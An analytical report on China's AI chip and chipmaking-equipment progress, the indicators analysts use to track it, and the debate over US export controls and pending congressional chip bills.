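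Many military tasks need far less computing power than a national chatbot does. For example, a small model running on a few chips can recognise objects in drone images. If the armed forces received 1% of Huawei's 2026 output, they would have the equivalent of about 8,800 H100s. That would be too little to compete with the largest US laboratories in training, but enough to run many specialised systems. China could therefore meet much of its military demand while its commercial laboratories were still short of chips.

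## Which signs do analysts track, and how far can each be trusted?

Analysts can follow Chinese chipmaking from the machines a factory orders to the data centres that run its chips. The earliest signs are usually the most ambiguous. A toolmaker's orders from China may rise a year or more before any extra AI chips are made, and the buyer may want the machines to make ordinary chips. A working data centre is better evidence, but it appears long after the factory changes that made it possible.

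### Tool imports and orders

China's customs service publishes the monthly value of imported chipmaking machines, and many foreign toolmakers report their sales by region. These figures are a fairly reliable record of spending, but they combine machines for advanced chips with machines for much simpler ones. They can also leave out restricted tools that reach China through another country.

Chinese companies also buy equipment early when they expect new controls. Patel and colleagues note that Japan and the Netherlands often match new US rules six months late or not at all, which gives Chinese factories time to order years' worth of equipment. CXMT stockpiled tools in 2024 because it expected the US government to put it on the Entity List. Equipment imports can then fall while factories are still starting to use the machines they stored.

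ASM (2026), a Dutch maker of deposition tools, said its sales to memory makers fell in 2025 because Chinese purchases had returned to normal after an unusually high 2024. ASM (2025) had already forecast a double-digit percentage fall in its Chinese revenue for 2026. Yet analysts expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to expand its total capacity by about a third in 2026.

China's share of a toolmaker's sales is even harder to interpret, because it also depends on how much other countries buy. In July 2025, ASML expected China to account for about 25% of its sales that year, but the actual share was 33%, according to Caixin Global's *ASML expects China revenue drop following backlog-fueled surge* (2026). ASML then forecast about 20% for 2026. Huxiu's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026) puts the company's latest forecast for total 2026 sales at €44–45 billion, 20% of which would still be about €9 billion.

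#### Besi's sales to China

Besi makes machines that attach dies to each other and to packages. Epoch AI treats Besi's sales in China as a useful but "noisy" sign of Chinese progress in packaging. Chinese customers accounted for about 27% of Besi's revenue in the first six months of 2025 and 45% in the last three. *BE Semiconductor Industries N.V. Announces Q4-25 and Full Year 2025 Results* (2026) provides the totals needed to convert these shares into euros.

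| | Average quarter, first half of 2025 | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total sales | €146 million | €166 million |
| Sales to China | €39 million | €75 million |
| Sales elsewhere | €107 million | €92 million |

Besi's sales to China nearly doubled, but China's share of its total sales also rose because sales elsewhere fell. If sales elsewhere had stayed at €107 million, China's share would have been 41%. Sales to China also started from a low level. Besi's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a long downturn among Chinese packaging firms, which had built too much capacity.

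Asked about the increase in February 2026, Besi's chief executive, Richard Blickman, said that sales to China include sales to foreign companies that assemble chips there. He also said that the Chinese market was growing rapidly, and linked Chinese demand for AI equipment to packages that place dies side by side. The increase is therefore fairly good evidence that China is expanding its capacity to package chips like the Ascend 950, but weak evidence about LogicFolding, which stacks logic dies.

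Besi's later orders are even easier to misread because the reported figures are worldwide totals. Orders reached €269.7 million in the first quarter of 2026, and van Gerven (2026), in *Besi sees orders double on hybrid-bonding demand*, attributes the growth mainly to hybrid bonding and AI packaging. Kitson (2026), in *Chip company Besi sees order intake rise sharply thanks to strong demand*, reports that they had risen to €342.6 million by the third quarter. In July, Besi said its latest hybrid bonding orders came from two existing customers and one large cloud company, and it did not mention a Chinese buyer.

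Epoch AI points out that LogicFolding depends most on machines that bond whole wafers. The main maker of these machines, EV Group, is privately owned and publishes no accounts, so the most relevant sales figures are not public.

The time between an equipment order and extra chips varies widely. Blickman said that many of Besi's machines take 12 to 16 weeks to build, but that its main customer in Taiwan needed more than three years to get hybrid bonding running for logic chips.

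### Factory construction

Companies and local governments announce new factories, often years before full production. Satellite images can confirm that a building exists, show its size and power connections, and sometimes reveal an unannounced project. They cannot show which machines are inside or whether they work.

The number of projects can mislead too. Besi's annual report lists plans for new packaging factories as of May 2025:

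| Place | Projects | Total cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 7 | $6.3 billion | $0.9 billion |
| United States | 6 | $24.5 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Taiwan | 4 | $26.1 billion | $6.5 billion |

China has the most projects but spends the least on each, one-seventh as much as Taiwan. Building in China may be cheaper, but a gap that large probably also means its factories are smaller or simpler. The list may leave out projects that Chinese companies have kept secret.

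### Wafer starts and SMIC's revenue

Wafer starts rise about five months before the resulting AI chips are finished. SMIC publishes its total revenue and capacity utilization, but not how many wafers it processes for AI chips. Estimates of China's advanced capacity therefore come from banks, research firms and anonymous sources, and differ by a factor of three or more.

When a chipmaker lists its shares, its prospectus can provide better figures for capacity, prices and costs, because auditors check the accounts and investors can sue over false statements. But a prospectus mostly describes past years, and it may combine figures for HBM and ordinary memory or leave out customers' names.

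Analysts can learn little about AI processors from revenue, as SMIC's record third quarter of 2026 shows. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports sales of $3.19 billion, up 6.1% from the previous quarter. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said demand for AI-related chips had grown faster than expected, citing BCD chips, which manage power, and specialty memory and controller chips. AI servers need these chips but use other processors for the main arithmetic.

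SMIC's sales rose by about $180 million over the quarter. If it charged, say, $10,000 for an advanced wafer, selling 6,000 more a month would account for the whole increase. That is more than the 4,500 a month needed for all the Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. But power and memory chips could also account for the whole increase, so the revenue figure is compatible with a large rise in AI chip production or with none.

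Ma also cites customs data showing that China's chip exports rose 111% in the first ten months of 2026, to $341 billion, as a sign of technological progress. Much of that increase could be due to higher prices, since CXMT's average memory price rose 57% in one quarter. Export figures also include chips that foreign companies make in China.

### Yields and memory output

Improving yield can raise chip output more than building a new factory. Doubling the yield doubles the number of working chips from the same number of wafers, and the gain comes within months. But chipmakers rarely publish yields for their advanced products, so most figures come from banks or unnamed people in the industry.

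A yield figure means little without the product, the stage of production and the number of wafers measured, as the conflicting estimates for CXMT's HBM3E show. A factory can get a high yield on a small trial batch and a much lower one in volume production.

Die size is an indirect sign of yield. If the Ascend 960 turned out to have much larger dies than the 950 on the same process, that would suggest SMIC's yields had improved.

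CXMT's revenue has the same weakness as SMIC's, because most of it comes from ordinary DRAM rather than HBM. Finding CXMT memory in an Ascend sold to a customer would be much better evidence that Chinese HBM was in commercial use.

#### What a teardown can establish

In a teardown, engineers open a chip, photograph its circuits and measure them under a microscope. This can prove that the chip exists and usually identifies its maker and manufacturing process. Combined with performance tests, a teardown can also expose weaknesses. For example, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that Huawei's phone chip has poor efficiency.

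A teardown cannot show a factory's yield, because the factory throws away the chips that fail. It also cannot show how many chips the factory made or what they cost to make. A chip from a run of a few thousand sold at a loss would look the same under a microscope as one from a profitable production line.

One chip may also be unrepresentative. Suppose 30% of Ascend 910Cs had SMIC logic dies and the rest had TSMC dies. A teardown of one random chip would find no SMIC die 70% of the time, and teardowns of five would find none 17% of the time (0.7⁵). The teardown that found TSMC dies in a 910C therefore does not prove that SMIC made no dies for other 910Cs.

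### Inferring smuggled memory from revenue

Epoch AI estimates HBM smuggling from the monthly revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, two companies that allegedly helped the memory reach China. It treats revenue above the normal level as smuggling:

smuggled memory = (actual revenue − normal revenue) / price per gigabyte

Epoch AI concludes that smuggling in 2025 provided enough memory for about 150,000 Ascend 910Cs, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte and that Huawei received 80% of the smuggled memory. At 128 gigabytes per chip and a packaging yield of 80%, those chips would need 24 million gigabytes. Total smuggling would then be 30 million gigabytes, worth about $450 million.

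The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. At $45 per gigabyte, the same revenue would buy enough memory for only 50,000 chips. That price is plausible because smuggled HBM reportedly costs several times the normal price. If a third of the extra revenue came from legal sales, the original estimate would fall to 100,000 chips. Rising memory prices can also increase a distributor's revenue even if it sells no more memory than usual.

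A fall in revenue is just as ambiguous. Patel and colleagues saw the two companies' revenue return to normal in 2025 and concluded that this smuggling route had probably closed, but they warned that other routes could exist. Unusual revenue can help investigators decide which companies to examine, but it is a poor measure of total smuggling. Epoch AI presents its own figure as a scenario.

### Finished chips and installed systems

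Counts of finished chips are a more direct measure, but Huawei does not regularly publish them. If IDC is right that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, Huawei would have to make about 930,000 in the second half, or 62% more, to reach Epoch AI's estimate for the year. CXMT's late start on HBM3E makes that harder. But the IDC and Epoch AI figures are not fully comparable, because IDC counts shipments and Epoch AI counts production.

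Companies and governments announce large installed systems, and public tenders sometimes list quantities, prices and specifications, including details that manufacturers do not advertise. The only recent accuracy figure for a Chinese lithography machine, for example, comes from a government contract. But a winning bid does not prove delivery, and an installed system may sit idle, so prices and limits on users are a useful check on whether new chips are easing the shortage.

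### Who gains from a high or low number

Chinese toolmakers have an incentive to advertise success. SMEE says that its dry lithography machines, an older type that uses no water between the lens and the wafer, have helped to produce more than 10 million wafers and operate more than 92% of the time. If the first figure counts a wafer each time it passes through a machine, and each machine handles 100 wafers an hour, about four machines could reach that total in three years. The claim could therefore be true and still be weak evidence of China's ability to make 7 nm chips.

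Foreign competitors may prefer to play down Chinese progress. Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026) reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says Chinese lithography companies have not made significant progress and are no competitive threat. He may be right, but he also needs to reassure shareholders. Rumours of a Chinese DUV breakthrough caused equipment makers' shares to fall sharply in July, Huxiu reports.

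Governments and companies have mixed incentives when they describe China's progress. US officials can use a low estimate of Huawei's output to argue that export controls work, or a high one to argue for tighter controls. High estimates also support Nvidia's argument that the controls only help Huawei. Chinese officials may want to show that the controls have failed, but a Chinese company that fears new sanctions may prefer to hide its progress.

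Anonymous sources can have any of these motives, and readers usually cannot tell which. Several news reports may also repeat one person's account. A leak is more convincing when physical evidence supports it, such as a chip that independent engineers can buy and examine.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2025, US officials estimated that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year. In September, Patel and colleagues called the figure "significantly off the mark", and later estimates support their criticism.

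| Forecast | Predicted | Later estimate or result |
|---|---|---|
| US officials: Ascends made in 2025 | up to 200,000 | about 800,000 |
| Patel and colleagues: Ascends made in 2026 without more foreign HBM | up to 300,000 | about 990,000 |
| Patel and colleagues: SMIC's advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025 | 45,000 | under 20,000 for all of China in early 2026 |
| Patel and colleagues: CXMT's total wafers a month at the end of 2025 | 300,000 | 265,000 |
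| Patel and colleagues: CXMT able to make HBM3E | probably in 2026 | mass production reportedly began in November 2026 |
| ASML: China's share of its 2025 sales | about 25% | 33% |

The officials' estimate looks about four times too low compared with the roughly 800,000 estimated by both Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues. Those two estimates rely on the same count of stockpiled HBM, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. McGuire's median case was 400,000, which would make the officials' estimate too low by a factor of two. The officials may also have left out chips with dies from TSMC.

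The forecasts of finished Ascend chips were too low because analysts underestimated stockpiles or Huawei's willingness to use slower memory. The forecasts of factory capacity were too high, perhaps because factories had bought some machines but were still waiting for others. Analysts who consider only what the rules allow China to buy will therefore probably miss some chips, and those who rely on planned factories will probably expect wafers too early.

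### What would count as real narrowing

China's output can grow quickly without catching up. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's annual output to roughly double each year, from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028. To keep its share of just under 4%, Huawei would have to make about 1.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027 and 3.8 million in 2028.

The table applies this standard to total output and to memory supply. The other thresholds are rough judgements about changes large enough to matter.

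| Sign | Latest value | Change that would indicate real narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese immersion DUV machines | about 5 planned for 2026 | at least 20 made in 2027, with steady use on 7 nm wafers |
| Besi's sales to China | about €75 million in the fourth quarter of 2025 | repeat orders for hybrid bonders from Chinese makers of AI chips |
| China's advanced logic wafers | under 20,000 a month in early 2026 | 60,000 finished wafers a month, with enough HBM to use them |
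| Yield of Ascend 950 logic dies | 35% to 48%, calculated from assumed defect rates | above 60%, or much larger dies on the same process |
| CXMT's HBM3E yield | 25% to 40% | above 60% after final testing, in volume production |
| AI chips that Chinese HBM3E could supply | 800,000 forecast for 2027 | 2 million or more in 2027 |
| Huawei's total output | 760,000 to 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 | well above 1.8 million in 2027 |
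| Price in China of a server with eight B300s | more than 20 million yuan in November 2026 | a large, lasting fall without more Nvidia imports |

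## What would these gains mean for the case for export controls?

Chinese progress weakens an export control when Chinese suppliers can make adequate substitutes for the controlled item in large enough numbers. By that standard, controls on chips for inference will probably weaken first and controls on lithography machines last. People who disagree about US policy also disagree about whether China, given easier access to American chips, would come to rely on them or build its own industry anyway.

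### Does Huawei's weakness show that the controls work?

McGuire argues that the controls work and that Washington should keep them. In December 2025, he calculated that the best US chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and would be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Even under his high estimate for Huawei, its output of computing power falls from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. If Huawei made 100 times as many chips by 2027, he says, it would still have less than half of Nvidia's total computing power.

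McGuire's 17-fold figure is out of date because Huawei has sped up its roadmap. The first Ascend 960 is now due about nine months earlier than he assumed, which roughly halves Nvidia's expected lead at 4-bit arithmetic in 2027. His forecast for total output holds up better because memory still limits how many chips Huawei can finish.

A growing gap is also weak evidence that the controls caused it. If Nvidia's output quadrupled while Huawei's doubled, the ratio between them would double even though Huawei's output had grown too. Specific shortages are better evidence. SMIC cannot buy EUV machines, and its transistors are about half as dense as TSMC's best. Huawei cannot legally buy foreign HBM, and half of its estimated 2026 chips use slower memory.

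These shortages do more to protect the US lead in frontier AI than to keep AI out of the Chinese military, because many military systems need only a few chips.

### Would selling chips keep China dependent?

David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser when the policy on H200s changed, argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Sacks thought this would preserve US leverage, while strict controls would push China to build its own chips. Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, made a similar case to Congress. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that he wants China to have access to older generations of chips so that it stays dependent on American technology.

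The argument is strongest for software. Engineers with Nvidia chips keep writing for CUDA, so Huawei gets fewer of the bug reports and improvements that its own software needs. Chen Jing, a Chinese technology analyst, says in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) that Nvidia's advantage will weaken once customers can run their models reliably on other chips.

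Sales would do much less to reduce Huawei's production. Their effect on China's computing power is

net gain = computing power imported − Chinese computing power displaced

Huawei already has more demand than it can meet, so imports would displace few of its chips. Khawam says the US cap would allow nearly 900,000 H200s into China, roughly twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of Chinese production is higher, at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and the H200s would add about 80% to that. China would still gain a lot of computing power in exchange for slower progress on Huawei's software.

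Beijing can also prevent dependence on US chips. It told companies not to buy Nvidia's H20, citing security, and later reportedly required them to buy Chinese chips alongside imported ones. McGuire thinks Beijing held back imports to bargain for better chips. But it was still keeping most H200s out of the mainland in November 2026, almost a year after Trump approved them, which suggests it also wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers.

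Wei Shaojun, vice-chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, said in January that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better". If Chinese leaders agree, they will accept American chips while they need them and keep paying for alternatives.

Washington's reversals make dependence on US chips less attractive. It banned the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again a few months later. Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade research institute, told Global Times that the United States loosens controls for a while and then revokes the licences. A Chinese company that expects this has good reason to keep a second supplier.

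Nvidia's H200 sales in China have been too small and too brief to test Sacks's theory properly. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that they made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Nvidia sold more in the third quarter, then stopped shipping.

### Did the controls speed up China's progress?

Chinese commentators often argue that US pressure backfires by forcing China to replace foreign technology. A stronger version of the argument is that this shift is now irreversible. The experts in Global Times say only that pressure could accelerate it. Chen expects Chinese chips to spread first in inference, and thinks companies will find it much harder to move the training of their next flagship models to them.

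China was trying to replace foreign chips long before October 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and added a second round in 2019. In 2015 it published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan to raise the domestic share of chips and other advanced products. Huawei released CANN in 2018, and SMIC was already shipping 7 nm-class chips before the first broad US controls.

However, some of that progress came after earlier restrictions. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and SMIC in 2020. The Dutch government blocked China's first purchase of an EUV machine in 2019, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). A fair comparison should therefore start before 2019 rather than in 2022.

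The controls probably sped up China's switch from foreign to domestic chipmaking equipment. Chinese suppliers' share of the country's equipment purchases more than tripled in the three years to 2025. The controls gave these suppliers customers they had failed to win with subsidies alone.

But replacing a foreign product can leave a company with a worse one. TSMC made Huawei's Kirin 9000 phone processor of 2020 on its first 5 nm process, which fits about 138 million transistors into a square millimetre. SMIC's process for the Kirin 9030 of late 2025 fits 113 million, so after five years of expensive progress, Huawei's phone chips were still less dense than the one it had lost access to.

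Without any controls, Huawei would probably still be ordering chips from TSMC, and SMIC might be using EUV. Chinese laboratories would also be buying far more from Nvidia, which earned 20–25% of its revenue in China before the controls, according to McGuire. China would probably make a smaller share of the chips it uses but have more computing power. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

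| Computing power available to China | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| From Chinese chips | 2 | 3 |
| From foreign chips | 18 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 6 |
| Chinese share | 10% | 50% |

In this example, the controls raise Chinese production by half and cut total computing power by 70%. A critic of the controls could cite the rise in production, and a supporter could cite the fall in computing power.

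The balance could change over time if the controls also make Chinese industry grow faster. If China's total gained 20% a year on the level it would have reached without controls, it would catch up after about 6.6 years (6 × 1.2^6.6 ≈ 20). At 50% a year, it would take about three years. People who think the next few years of AI will matter most therefore have more reason to accept faster Chinese substitution later.

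#### Evidence that could separate controls from industrial policy

Researchers could compare tools that the United States controls with those it does not. If Chinese suppliers gained market share equally fast in both groups, Chinese state policy would be a better explanation for the gains than export controls. There are a few signs of this. For example, Naura has developed a hybrid bonding machine, a type of tool that US rules do not restrict for China as a whole. But Naura's customers may fear that Washington will restrict these machines later.

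The timing of orders would also help show whether the controls caused a factory to switch to a Chinese tool. A factory that switched just after losing access to the foreign tool was probably responding to the controls. If it switched while it could still buy the foreign one, the more likely reasons would be subsidies, price or quality.

A third test is what customers do when a foreign product becomes available again. Chinese companies still wanted H200s after years of using Ascends, and Beijing had to restrict imports, which suggests that many companies would go back to Nvidia if they could. If the shift to Chinese chips lasts, it looks more likely to be because of government policy than because customers prefer them. Wei also said that China's determination to innovate independently would not waver even if it imported Nvidia chips. If so, that determination did not come from the controls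 and would continue if they were lifted.

### Should controls on tools and memory come first?

Some supporters of controls care most about chipmaking equipment because it determines how many chips China can make later. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that without the most critical machines and parts China "can't make their own chips". IO+ reports that FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group, calls DUV lithography the most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain.

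A rough calculation shows how much computing power one immersion DUV machine could support. If the machine averages 200 wafers an hour, runs 90% of the time and must make 60 exposures for each finished wafer, it could make the exposures for about 2,160 finished wafers a month. At the yields assumed earlier for the Ascend 950, those wafers would provide about 260,000 H100-equivalents a year, or 1.3 million over five years, which is more than twice the computing power of the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong.

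This calculation assumes that the factory has all the other tools it needs and that Huawei can get enough memory. Huawei cannot get enough in 2026, so another lithography machine at SMIC would add few finished AI chips. Controls on the tools that make HBM, especially those that etch and fill the vertical holes, therefore affect Huawei's output sooner. Lithography will matter more if CXMT solves the memory shortage.

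New controls also cannot remove machines already in China. IO+ reports that Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that more than 300 are thought to be running. Mast's claim therefore applies better to future expansion than to current production. Controls on tools also don't stop Chinese companies from importing or renting finished chips while their own factories catch up.

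### When does a control lose its force?

The effect of denying an item to a buyer depends on the alternative:

buyer's loss = value of the foreign item − value of what the buyer can get instead

Chinese chips can reduce this loss only for companies that can get them, so to be a substitute they have to be plentiful as well as good.

Congress has considered writing a similar test into law. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), an April version of the MATCH Act, would require US agencies to review chipmaking equipment every year and develop a method for judging whether China makes a tool "in high volume" and with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. The capability standard may be too strict. SMIC could use a Chinese DUV machine for its coarser layers long before the machine matched ASML's, so a control could lose much of its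 effect while the tool still counted as a choke point.

| Item | Is the Chinese substitute good enough? | Is there enough of it? | When the control could lose most of its force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for inference | for many tasks | no | after 2028, if Alibaba's forecast of shortages is right |
| Chips for training | sometimes, after much tuning | no | probably later than for inference |
| HBM | close to an older foreign generation | enough for about 800,000 chips in 2027 | after 2028 |
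| Etching and deposition tools | for many steps | more than 40% of purchases | within a few years for some types |
| Immersion DUV machines | unproven at 7 nm | about five planned for 2026 | between 2028 and the mid-2030s |
| EUV machines | no working chips yet | no | probably the late 2030s |

The dates are rough judgements based on the earlier forecasts. They depend on one another, because a Chinese chip can replace one of Nvidia's while still using foreign memory and logic dies that China made on ASML machines. As controls on finished chips weaken, controls on memory and tools become more important because they limit how many substitutes China can make.

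Chinese progress in one product is a poor reason to relax controls on every product. Selling China an item that it already makes in large quantities would help it little, but selling it HBM in 2027 would help a great deal, because Huawei could use the memory to finish chips that it otherwise could not.

### Three bills in the annual defence bill

Congress is close to voting on three measures that would write some of these controls into law. On 8 December, negotiators released the text of the annual defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (US House of Representatives, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) says the text combines the committee's June version with the one the House passed in July. The text includes all three chip measures, and the House could vote on it within days, according to *US House set to consider defense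 bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). As of 9 December, neither chamber had approved the negotiated text.

#### The AI Overwatch Act

The version of the AI Overwatch Act that a House committee approved in January would make the Commerce Department notify Congress 30 days before licensing chips like the H200 for China. Congress could then pass a resolution to block the sale, but the president could veto it. Khawam notes that members have introduced about 300 such resolutions against arms sales and have never stopped a sale this way. The act's main effect would probably be to make chip sales public and politically risky.

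The December text is stricter on more powerful chips. McGuire told Reuters that it would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and require a licence rule for remote access. Blackwell chips already face a presumption of denial, and BIS introduced a rule on remote access in November. The new law would therefore mainly limit the president's power to relax the rules in a deal with Beijing, with less effect on current supply.

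#### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act targets smuggling. An early text published by the House Select Committee on China would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before they can be exported, starting within 180 days of passage. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would also accept on-site audits, or certificates from a US company that operates the chips.

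In one method in that draft, a trusted server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler could delay the reply but not speed up the signal. The method would do little about older chips already in China.

Industry groups object that tracking would make foreign customers distrust American products. Roll Call reports that the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia and Google, asked congressional leaders to leave the measure out of the defence bill. Nvidia has since said it will require some cloud customers outside the United States to use its own tracking software (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

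#### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict chipmaking tools as strictly as the United States does. The original bill would have banned exports of DUV machines to all of China and named five Chinese chip companies for tighter restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. It gave allies 150 days to adopt equivalent rules, after which Washington would extend its own rules to foreign tools made with American technology.

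The House's April version gave allies 240 days, extendable once by 60, and would have expired after five years. It would also have let Washington claim authority over any machine containing any amount of controlled American content. Faisal reports that negotiators returned to 150 days and softened the servicing rules, so that ASML would need US permission to maintain restricted tools in China rather than being banned from doing so. McGuire says the December text is weaker than the original but would still stop the use of US technology in exports of several important tools that China can now buy.

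If Washington usually refused permission, Chinese factories would gradually lose output as their existing machines broke down. If it usually granted permission, the law would mainly restrict new purchases.

### Dutch objections and Chinese retaliation

The Dutch government wants Congress to drop the MATCH Act, according to IO+. The usual estimate of ASML's loss is $1–1.5 billion in service revenue, but IO+ says up to $9 billion of Chinese sales could be at risk. Critics also warn that without ASML's support, Chinese companies could take apart, modify and copy its machines. Dutch critics see a double standard, since Washington let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds.

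John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, argues that China will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push the company out of the market. China's DUV programme lends his argument some support, and engineers there are already copying foreign machines. But the bill's ban on sales would also give Chinese toolmakers more customers. The case for it therefore depends on whether China would lose more production in the next few years than its toolmakers would gain from the extra orders.

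China's response could also affect the cost to allies. In July its embassy in Washington condemned the three bills as a threat to global supply chains but named no countermeasures (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Observers expect Beijing to further limit exports of critical raw materials, according to IO+. Under decrees China adopted in 2026, a foreign company could also face large penalties if it broke a contract in order to comply with another country's sanctions. If ASML had promised to service a machine and Washington refused permission, the company might have to break either US or Chinese law.
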